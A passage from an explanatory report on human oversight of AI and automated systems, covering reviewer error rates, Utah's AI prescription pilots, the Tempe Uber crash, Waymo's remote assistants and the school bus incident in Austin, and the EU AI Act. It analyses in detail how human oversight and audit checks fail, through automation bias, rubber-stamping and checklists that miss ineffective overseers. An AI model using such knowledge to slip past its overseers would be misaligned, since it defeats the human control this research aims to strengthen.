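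Seeded errors would quickly expose the contractor who chose at random. Someone guessing on 20 comparisons where one answer is clearly better has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at least 18 right. Seeded errors would be much less effective at catching people who use AI, because a good model would probably get clear comparisons right. The company would then see excellent scores without getting the human judgement it was paying for.

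OpenAI's suppliers instead use a second layer of people to review the graders' work. According to Cox, an internal document told these reviewers to judge overall patterns and not to tell graders why they suspected AI use, since that would make it easier to hide. This makes sense for catching cheats, but it deprives honest graders of feedback. Employers may need to separate feedback from investigations, explaining seeded errors to graders in full but sharing less about suspected cheating.

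#### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each misses a share *m* of the errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss 16%, so the pair catches 84%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 28%. If it is 1, the second reviewer catches nothing new. False alarms can also add up. If either reviewer can stop an output, and each independently rejects 5% of correct outputs, the pair will stop nearly 10% of them.

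People who review the same AI output are likely to make similar mistakes because they see the same wrong answer, often with the same persuasive explanation. EU law requires two people to confirm some biometric identifications, but two officers who look at the same suggested match are less independent than two who search separately. Checking the output with a second AI model may not solve this either, because models trained on similar data can miss the same errors.

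People may also work less hard when they know someone else is checking. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek found that people who monitored an automated system with a colleague checked it less than people who worked alone. This could explain why having a partner did not reduce errors in Skitka's cockpit experiment.

One plausible, inexpensive way to make two reviewers more independent did not improve cancer detection in a trial of about 1.2 million women screened in England. Two radiologists normally read each batch of mammograms in the same order, so both might be tired when they reach the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) had the second radiologist read some batches in the opposite order. The radiologists found cancer in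 0.88% of women with the new order and 0.87% with the old one, so fatigue within a batch was probably not causing many misses.

### The price of saying no

An overseer who notices an error may still let it through if stopping it would cause trouble at work. McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that current arrangements penalise the person who overrides the system. This is an opinion piece with no measurements, but the Polish job centres and Robodebt described earlier show that managers can discourage overrides by forbidding them or setting volume targets.

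Legal liability can work in the same direction. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, but about 73% did when an AI system had flagged the bleed. A radiologist who rejects a flag therefore risks more blame if the flag is correct. Following a wrong flag usually carries less risk for the radiologist, because the patient is more likely to have an unnecessary scan than a lasting injury. Radiologists may be safest following every flag, which defeats the purpose of oversight.

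People can still resist a wrong recommendation when overriding it takes extra effort. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against other information they had, including what the caller had told them.

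Removing penalties is therefore worth doing, but rewarding overrides could make people override the AI too often. Paying for correct decisions avoids that bias, though it works only if people can tell which decisions are correct. In the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, larger rewards made people rely less on wrong answers. The bonuses in Recchia and colleagues' second study did not stop freelancers from becoming more confident in wrong answers about unfamiliar subjects. Employers also need to know which decisions were correct before they can pay for them, so they may have to base rewards on seeded errors.

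### Training and design compared

Skitka's cockpit experiment is one of the few that varied both training and design. Training helped more, but the only design change was the word "Verify" on the screen. The experiment did not test a display that drew attention to the gauges, which might have worked better.

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *"Why is 'Chicago' Deceptive?"*, combined training and on-screen help in a task where people had to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Some people first completed a tutorial based on patterns that a machine-learning model had found, and some received help from a model during the task. The tutorials improved performance both with and without this help, so the on-screen help did not make training redundant. However, the study measured how well people classified reviews, which is a related but different skill from catching a model's mistakes.

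A system's design can also give overseers the knowledge that training is supposed to provide. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how an AI system performed on particular types of cases. Across three tasks with 225 participants, these descriptions could help people identify the AI's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. A course could teach the same facts, but an employer can update an on-screen note as soon as it finds a new failure.

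These results suggest that training and design often depend on each other. A confidence display helps little if the overseer doesn't know what to do with a doubtful case, and an overseer who knows how to check a diagnosis still needs the original scan to do it. Design has a clear advantage where it removes the need for vigilance, as automatic braking does in cars. Similarly, an overseer doesn't have to watch for attempts to delete a database if the AI system is unable to delete it.

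### The argument that oversight protects bad systems

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks improving overseers and interfaces can distract from a more basic problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input.

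Green argues that people can't provide the protection that human oversight policies assume. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Giving people real discretion doesn't reliably help either. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges often override risk-assessment algorithms, frequently to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. None of the documents that call for meaningful oversight define it precisely.

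Green then argues that these policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. If everyone assumes a person will catch mistakes, agencies feel safer adopting an unreliable algorithm, and its developers face less pressure to fix it. Courts in Indiana and Wisconsin, for example, accepted the use of risk scores in criminal sentencing partly because judges remained free to disagree with them. When something goes wrong, the person who failed to override the algorithm can take the blame.

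Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification. A training certificate would satisfy the evidence requirement only if the agency could show that certified people catch the system's errors.

Defenders of human oversight reply that it can work under the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues name the four described earlier: power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. Gaube and colleagues add that one person shouldn't have to do all the overseeing. They distinguish overseers who correct individual outputs from those who look for patterns across many outputs and those who enforce legal requirements. A welfare officer who sees one case at a time can't tell whether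 an algorithm treats women worse than men, but someone who compares thousands of decisions can.

This reply shows that Green's evidence doesn't rule out good oversight. In a study Green acknowledges, child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught an algorithm's errors. But listing the conditions for good oversight doesn't show that organisations usually meet them or can afford to. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight may sometimes be impossible, and that poor oversight can create an illusion of control. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who bears the burden of proof. Green's demand for evidence before deployment seems right for high-stakes systems, since it prevents false reassurance when oversight fails and does little harm when oversight works.

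### Testing the system in stages

Utah is trying one way to collect some of that evidence. Its programme can give companies a temporary exemption from state rules. In October 2026, the health company Nolla began a pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

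Published accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, and that the final sample is 10% of prescriptions each month. To advance, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and does not treat severe acne.

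Other Utah pilots cover renewals of existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce set stricter numerical targets for Legion, whose system renews psychiatric medication. Physicians review the system's first 250 decisions before the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 99%.

This approach puts the burden of proof on the system and tests the version that patients will use, at least until the company changes it. It also partly addresses Green's concern about accountability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs and from implying that the state endorses its product.

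However, the test of the system still depends on the people who oversee it. Suppose the AI makes a wrong choice for 10% of patients, and physicians notice half of these mistakes while accepting every correct choice. They would agree with the AI 95% of the time, and the system would pass. The test would provide better evidence if physicians wrote their own prescriptions before seeing the AI's, and deliberately inserted errors would show how many mistakes they miss. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that one of the overseeing physicians is also Nolla's chief medical adviser, which raises a concern about independence. It also reports that, according to the company, clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, so the 95% target may be easy to meet.

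Small samples can't rule out rare harms. If the system seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients would be seriously harmed. The final sample is weaker still. If 20 of 1,000 monthly prescriptions were wrong, a physician who checked a random 10% and noticed 60% of the errors in that sample would have a 29% chance of finding none. That chance of missing every error is more acceptable for acne cream than it would be for heart medication.

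Human review can reassure officials, as it did in Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews nearly 200 common medications. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that the state had not consulted the board and that patients could stay on outdated treatments for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, arguing in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician was reviewing every renewal.

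Green warns about this kind of reasoning, because having a reviewer doesn't show how many errors the reviewer catches. The state did have other evidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports that after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that the cases where physicians disagreed with the AI carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. But those cases include only the mistakes that physicians noticed. The state could learn about the mistakes they missed by having different physicians judge a random sample of the same patients without seeing the AI's decision.

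## What has happened where the overseers of self-driving cars are licensed?

Most people who supervise self-driving cars need a driver's licence, either by law or because their employer requires one. No study seems to have compared them with unlicensed overseers, so the evidence comes mainly from investigations of incidents. In two well-documented cases, a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and the school bus incident in Austin in 2026, investigators have not found that a missing licence played a part.

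These overseers do three jobs. A test driver sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and the system, and must be ready to take over at any moment. A remote driver does some or all of the driving from somewhere else. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot handle, but does not drive it. These definitions come from *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in 2026.

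Companies don't always keep these jobs separate. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote assistants can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's American staff can make a stopped car move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, though Waymo said they had done this only in training.

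### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 45 miles per hour and detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking when it could only soften a crash, and relied on the test driver to step in.

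The test driver was looking down at her phone until about one second before impact. A car at 45 miles per hour travels 20 metres in that time, and most people take longer than that to touch the brake. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard needs about 60 metres to stop, so she would have had to notice Herzberg roughly three seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

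A stricter licence or a better course on the technology probably wouldn't have prevented the crash. The NTSB ruled out the test driver's licensing, experience and knowledge of the automated system as factors. It blamed her distraction, which it called a typical effect of "automation complacency", meaning that people stop monitoring a system they have come to rely on. The gradual decline in attention that Mackworth measured doesn't explain the crash well, because the phone distracted her throughout the trip. She had put it beside her at the start, so she seems to have assumed before setting off that she wouldn't need to intervene.

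Uber could have dealt with the test driver's phone use in ways that did not depend on her qualifications. The Associated Press reported that the company had cameras monitoring its test drivers but did not spot-check whether they were paying attention. If she had used her phone on earlier trips, a few minutes of footage could have revealed it. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut back to one test driver per car less than five months before the crash. A colleague in the next seat would have had a good chance of noticing the phone, although two people sharing a monitoring task may each check less.

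Uber had also switched off Volvo's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection. Uber had therefore made the car more dependent on its test driver while doing less to make sure the driver was watching.

After the crash, Uber improved its training, put a second person in each car and turned the braking systems back on. It also changed its software, and said the new version would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because Uber made these changes together, nobody can say how much the training contributed. The NTSB asked Arizona to require companies to submit a plan for managing inattentive drivers before testing on its roads, and to have experts review each plan, but it did not recommend stricter licences.

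### California's rules

California regulates the overseers of self-driving cars. It already had training and driving-record requirements for test drivers, and on April 28, 2026, it adopted rules that also cover overseers who work remotely.

| | Test driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual state permit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Driver's licence | Held for at least three years | Held for at least three years | Any valid licence |
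| Clean driving record | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training | Manufacturer's programme | Training and certification for each type of task | Training and certification for each type of request |
| Manufacturer must describe how it will reduce fatigue | No | Yes | No |

A clean record means no more than one point for traffic violations, no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone, and no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years.

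According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some provisions took effect immediately and others would follow over the coming months. The sections on test drivers, remote drivers and assistants give no separate dates. Companies had until July 1 to provide an emergency phone line that trained staff answer within 30 seconds.

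The state permits don't certify that anyone is good at overseeing a self-driving car. The manufacturer runs the training and confirms to the state that each test driver has completed it and has a clean record. Test drivers must learn the system's capabilities and limits behind the wheel, which could give them some experience of its failures. They must also take defensive driver training, including practice in recovering from hazardous situations, although such courses have a poor record of reducing crashes. The rules require test drivers to monitor the car actively, but the sections on their work don't require the company to check that they do, so a driver like the one in Tempe could look at a phone and still meet every requirement on paper.

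#### Who certifies the assistants

The rules require the manufacturer to train and assess remote assistants and to keep a list of the requests each person may answer. They do not name a certifier or set a state examination, so in practice the manufacturer will presumably certify its own staff.

This certificate suits oversight better than a driver's licence in one respect, which is that its assessment is specific to the job. The assessment must cover the automated system, the tools for assisting it and when to pass a problem to someone else, and it must show whether the person is ready for the specific type of request. The experiments on training suggest that specific preparation is more useful than general knowledge.

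However, the company sets the pass mark and can decide what counts as a type of request. It could certify people separately for questions about school buses, or group these with all other questions about what the cameras show. It must send the state a new course outline after any major change to the training, but the section on assistants does not require the company to retrain or retest anyone when the driving software changes.

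#### The permit that California dropped

California originally proposed requiring every remote assistant to have a state permit. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, told the state that the city supported the idea. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* gives three reasons for dropping it: assistants guide the car but do not drive it, permits are meant to help the state oversee driving records, and permits for people who may change jobs often would burden the industry.

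In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, disputes the claim that assistants don't drive. He argues that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. California's definitions partly support this argument, because they count recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task. But they also define a remote assistant as someone who supplies information when the car cannot manage a situation, so the state clearly intended to treat this work separately.

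Koopman seems right that these answers can matter as much as steering, but that doesn't mean the permit would have made them more accurate. The permit would have helped the state check driving records, and it is unclear why someone with a clean record would be better at interpreting a camera image.

### Senator Markey's investigation

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. Waymo replied that half of its assistants worked overseas and needed a local driver's licence but not a US one. In its report, Markey's office calls a US licence "the most basic road safety requirement" and describes Waymo's policy as an unprecedented safety risk. At the other six companies, all assistants held US licences, except a few at Motional who could not get one because of a physical disability.

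In its defence, Waymo says that its assistants advise the car and do not drive it. It told Markey that the automated system can reject their suggestions. In February, before the report came out, Waymo also said that all assistants hold driver's licences and that it reviews their driving histories. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the California DMV confirmed that it considers a foreign licence valid, which allows companies to keep assistants abroad.

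Markey's office reasonably argues that traffic rules differ between countries. In many places, for example, drivers don't have to stop for a school bus. But requiring a US licence is an indirect way to make sure assistants know the rules. Each state sets its own traffic laws, so someone who passed a test in Michigan has not shown that they know the law in Texas. A company could instead test every assistant on the rules of each place where its cars operate. It is also unclear how much the ordinary road test reduces crashes even among people who drive.

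The report couldn't show whether overseas assistants make more mistakes, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants help the cars. It does report that signals take 250 milliseconds to travel between Waymo's cars and its overseas assistants, compared with 150 for those in the United States. An extra tenth of a second could be dangerous when someone is driving a car remotely at high speed, but it should matter much less when an assistant is advising a stopped car.

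California's new reporting rules won't fill this gap. Companies must report total mileage, crashes, cars stuck in traffic lanes and certain system failures. If an assistant's wrong answer leads to none of these events, it might come to light only if a police officer sees the car break the law. Nobody outside the companies can compare assistants with different licences or training without knowing how many requests they answered and how many answers were wrong.

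A stricter licence rule could also reduce the number of assistants available if Waymo had to replace its overseas staff and was slow to do so. The remaining assistants would then have more requests to answer and less time for each. In February, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This can work only if few cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, traffic signals went dark and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more on 1,593 occasions. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

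### The school bus in Austin

The assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin on January 12 was in Michigan, so moving all of Waymo's assistants to the United States would not have prevented the mistake. The NTSB published a preliminary account in March, when it was still working out the probable cause.

The bus had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up students on an undivided road with two lanes in each direction. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The Waymo car, which had no passengers, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and drove past after the assistant answered "No".

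Waymo had recently fixed a different problem with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes that problem to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predicted what other vehicles would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on November 17, eight weeks before the Austin incident on January 12, in which the car waited until a person gave it false information.

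#### A US licence

In its account, the NTSB does not say whether the assistant held a US licence. Studying for one could teach someone that drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus on an undivided road. But the question the car sent was about what the assistant could see, not about the law. Someone who had never driven could have answered it correctly from a clear picture of flashing red lights.

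Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, even though their drivers presumably had licences and could see it directly instead of through a camera. Some may not have known the law, and others may have ignored it or failed to notice the signals.

#### Better training

The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No", so it is unclear whether training would have helped. Practice with pictures of school buses could have prevented the mistake if the assistant didn't know what to look for, but it would have helped less if the image was unclear or out of date.

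The assistant may also have grown used to answering "No". If most of these questions concern parked school buses or other large vehicles, active signals would be rare, and people tend to miss rare targets. Waymo could check this by counting how often the correct answer is "Yes" and how often assistants miss it.

#### A different question

The question combined two facts, so "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Two separate questions would have made the assistant consider each fact and might have exposed a misunderstanding. Asking about the stop arms might also have helped, because they stayed out, while the red lights were strobing and a single image could have caught them between flashes. The NTSB's account doesn't describe what the assistant saw, so this is only one possible explanation.

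Waymo could also have worded the question so that a careless answer kept the car stopped. For example, the car could wait until an assistant confirmed that the stop arms had folded in and the lights were off. Someone who answered "No" out of habit would then cause a delay instead of a traffic violation. This change would cost little compared with retraining everyone, although people could also get into the habit of answering "Yes".

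#### A car that can reject the answer

Waymo's assurance that its cars can reject bad suggestions did not hold in Austin. This is a hard problem, because a car asks for help when it is unsure, and it then has little basis for overruling the person who answers. Suppose that its sensors indicate a 60% chance that the signals are active, and that assistants are right 95% of the time. After the answer "No", the chance that the signals are active is

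0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 7%

A 7% chance of being wrong is far too high with children boarding a bus, when the alternative is usually a short wait, though in many other situations it would make sense to drive on. Training that made assistants right 99% of the time would reduce the chance to about 1.5%. Alternatively, asking a second assistant and moving only if both answered "No" would reduce it to about 0.4%, provided their mistakes were unrelated.

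The car could also stay put whenever its sensors indicated a substantial chance that the bus's signals were active. It would pass no buses illegally in cases like this one, but it would wait unnecessarily 40% of the time. It would also need a way to start moving again if the bus had broken down or parked. San Francisco's power cut showed how much trouble cars can cause when they stop and wait, so this rule is easier to justify for school buses than for every uncertain situation.

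#### Keeping the cars away

The Austin school district had already proposed a solution that did not depend on the software or the assistants. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, noted in a letter to Waymo that the district had documented 19 illegal passes and had asked the company to stop operating when students were commonly picked up or dropped off. Like the night-driving limits in graduated licensing, this would have reduced exposure to a known danger. It would have prevented the January 12 incident if the restricted hours had included 7:55 a.m. Waymo would have lost business at busy times, and its customers would have had to travel some other way.

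Federal regulators are still examining whether Waymo has solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing the software fix in November, and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires someone to catch the violation. To learn whether the assistants have improved, NHTSA would also need to separate cases where a car acted alone from cases where it followed an assistant's answer.

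## What do laws and professional certificates now require of AI overseers?

The EU's AI Act will require organisations to choose competent, trained overseers for many AI systems, but it won't require overseers to pass an exam or hold a licence. Its main oversight rules take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. Private certificates do involve exams, but these test knowledge of AI governance more than the ability to catch an AI system's errors. California requires robotaxi companies to certify each remote assistant for particular types of request.

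### How the AI Act divides the work

The Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score credit or help diagnose patients. The rules give separate duties to the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a hospital buys software that looks for bleeds on head scans, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

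According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the outputs correctly, override them and stop the system safely. The provider can build in features that help with this, recommend measures to the deployer, or both. For the head scans, it might add a button that hides the software's marks, or advise the hospital to limit how many scans each radiologist checks in a shift.

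Under Article 26(2), the deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The requirements for authority and support address the problem in the Polish job centres, where some managers forbade advisors to override the algorithm. But the article doesn't define "necessary", so the deployer has to decide what is necessary and defend that decision if a regulator asks.

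Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from this rule as disproportionate, and these are some of the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

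None of these provisions specifies an exam or a licence, though other laws may require one for the overseer's profession, as they do for radiologists.

### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on July 27, 2026. It postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording, and it weakened a separate duty in Article 4 to make staff literate in AI.

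The old Article 4 covered every provider and deployer, not just those with high-risk systems. They had to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy "to their best extent", according to the European Commission's *Article 4* page. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an "obligation of means". The European Union says it made the change because a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on small ones.

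This change probably matters little for oversight. Even under the old wording, employers did not have to measure what their staff knew, according to a Q&A posted by AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency. It is also unclear whether general literacy courses help people catch errors.

The new wording still gives employers a reason to collect certificates. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that Article 4 requires neither certification nor standardised training. But it adds that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results, and it recommends keeping records of who took part in training. A certificate of attendance helps provide that record even if the course taught nothing. The guidance suggests teaching how AI works, its risks, the law and material specific to each person's role. It does not mention practice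 at finding a system's errors, though its list isn't meant to be complete.

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Provider and deployer | Measures to support AI literacy | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
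| Article 14 | Provider | A system that people can oversee effectively | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| Article 14(5) | Provider, through measures that bind the deployer's use | Two people to confirm a biometric match, with exceptions | December 2, 2027 |

The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, so the hospital with the head-scan software has until August 2028.

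Some deployers may never have to comply. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. A company could keep using a hiring system released in 2027 without giving its overseers the training or authority that Article 26 requires. Further copies of the same model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change. Frequent updates may end the exemption for many modern systems, but providers and regulators could disagree about which updates are significant.

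The European Union also told the Commission to identify, by August 2027, products already covered by safety laws that protect people as well as the AI Act would. The Commission may then relax Article 14 for those products, but not Article 26. A hospital might therefore have to find competent overseers for a tool whose maker had fewer duties under the Act to make it easy to oversee. That should not matter if the other law is equally protective, but product safety law has seldom had to deal with automation bias.

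### Who is responsible for automation bias

The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls much of what causes it. Laux and Ruschemeier call this an asymmetry. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides who checks the output and how many cases they get, and affects how tired they get. Even if a provider supplied excellent warnings, a hospital could undermine them by giving each radiologist only 15 seconds per scan.

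Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together. They reason that if automation bias is serious enough to name in the law, people who don't know about it lack the "necessary" training that deployers must select for. They call this reading plausible but not certain, and no court seems to have ruled on it. A ruling is unlikely soon because the rules don't apply yet.

They also worry that providers will try to make overseers aware of automation bias just by putting a paragraph about it in the manual. They think this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. This reading seems right, but it sets a high standard for awareness, since explaining the bias only partly protected the students in Skitka's cockpit experiment.

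A cautious provider might go too far the other way and design its system to make overseers doubt everything. This would burden the deployer and the people whose cases the system handles. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this burden to keep decisions in human hands, though the Act's text doesn't explain the choice.

#### Proving it afterwards

A provider that breaches Article 14 can face a substantial fine, but a regulator would struggle to prove automation bias from a single bad decision. Laux and Ruschemeier think re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much, so regulators would have to rely on experts who review the conditions and the records. Time stamps might show, for example, that an overseer approved 200 loan decisions in four seconds each, which is too fast to have read the files. But they would not show that an overseer had opened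 the right file and failed to take it in, as some students did in the spacecraft experiments.

It can be hard to say whether an overseer made the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which an AI system picks job candidates for interview. Its provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's rule. An overseer who lets the result stand may have trusted the system too much, or may reasonably have judged the process fair. With numbers this small, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law also doesn't rely on a fixed percentage, so we can't tell from the provider's rule whether the overseer was wrong.

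### Checklists and tests

Oversight would be easier to judge before anything goes wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to do this.

An auditor with a checklist would confirm that certain measures exist. Langer and colleagues give sample items, such as whether the overseer has learned about the tendency to overtrust AI, whether they have been adequately trained in the system's capacities and limits, and whether there is a stop button. Such a check takes little effort and can reveal that a stop button is missing. But Uber's test driver in Tempe would probably have passed much of the checklist, since investigators ruled out her knowledge of the automated system as a factor in the crash.

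The alternative is to watch overseers work for a set period and count how often they notice bad outputs, step in when they should and override correctly. This measures much more directly whether oversight reduces harm, but it requires people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat such a test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

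The work an employer must do to estimate its team's detection rate depends heavily on how rare errors are. If the team catches 30 of 50 errors, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the team would have to check about 2,500 outputs to encounter 50 errors, which takes about 42 hours at a minute each. A large hospital could spare the time, but a small firm with one overseer might not be able to. Someone would also have to establish which outputs were wrong.

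Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, perhaps by running a test when a checklist gives unclear results. This seems to miss the most worrying cases, where the checklist looks perfect and the overseers approve everything, because an auditor who saw only the checklist would have no reason to run a test. It would be better to choose when to test based on the stakes, so that auditors test any system that can kill someone, whatever the checklist shows.

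Langer and colleagues warn that without a clear standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available. Small companies may instead avoid useful AI systems for fear of breaking a rule they can't interpret.

#### Guidelines and a draft standard

The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, among others. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the Commission's plans for 2026, which include guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. No final guidelines on human oversight seem to have appeared by early December.

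The Commission has published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft wouldn't let a company avoid high-risk status for its system by adding a human reviewer. This would close a loophole similar to the one Green criticises in bans on solely automated decisions. The reviewer could still approve everything, but the system would remain subject to the other high-risk rules.

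A European standard could settle more of the details. Companies that follow a standard the EU has formally adopted for this purpose can presume they comply with the parts of the Act it covers. In August, Germany's standards body, DIN, published a draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and took public comments until October 7. The draft is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service.

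The draft standard has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for that bias, overload, reviewing who has been assigned to oversight, and training material. The testing clause would bring the standard close to the empirical tests that Langer and colleagues describe if it requires providers to measure how often people accept wrong outputs, but it would add little to a checklist if providers only have to test whether overseers can define the bias.

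Only one clause specifically addresses reviewers' competence, and it applies to remote biometric identification. Another clause there covers their independence. Europe's standards bodies have also drafted requirements for a different job, in CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025). Advising a company on how it should use AI takes different skills from checking the AI's outputs all day.

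### What private certificates test

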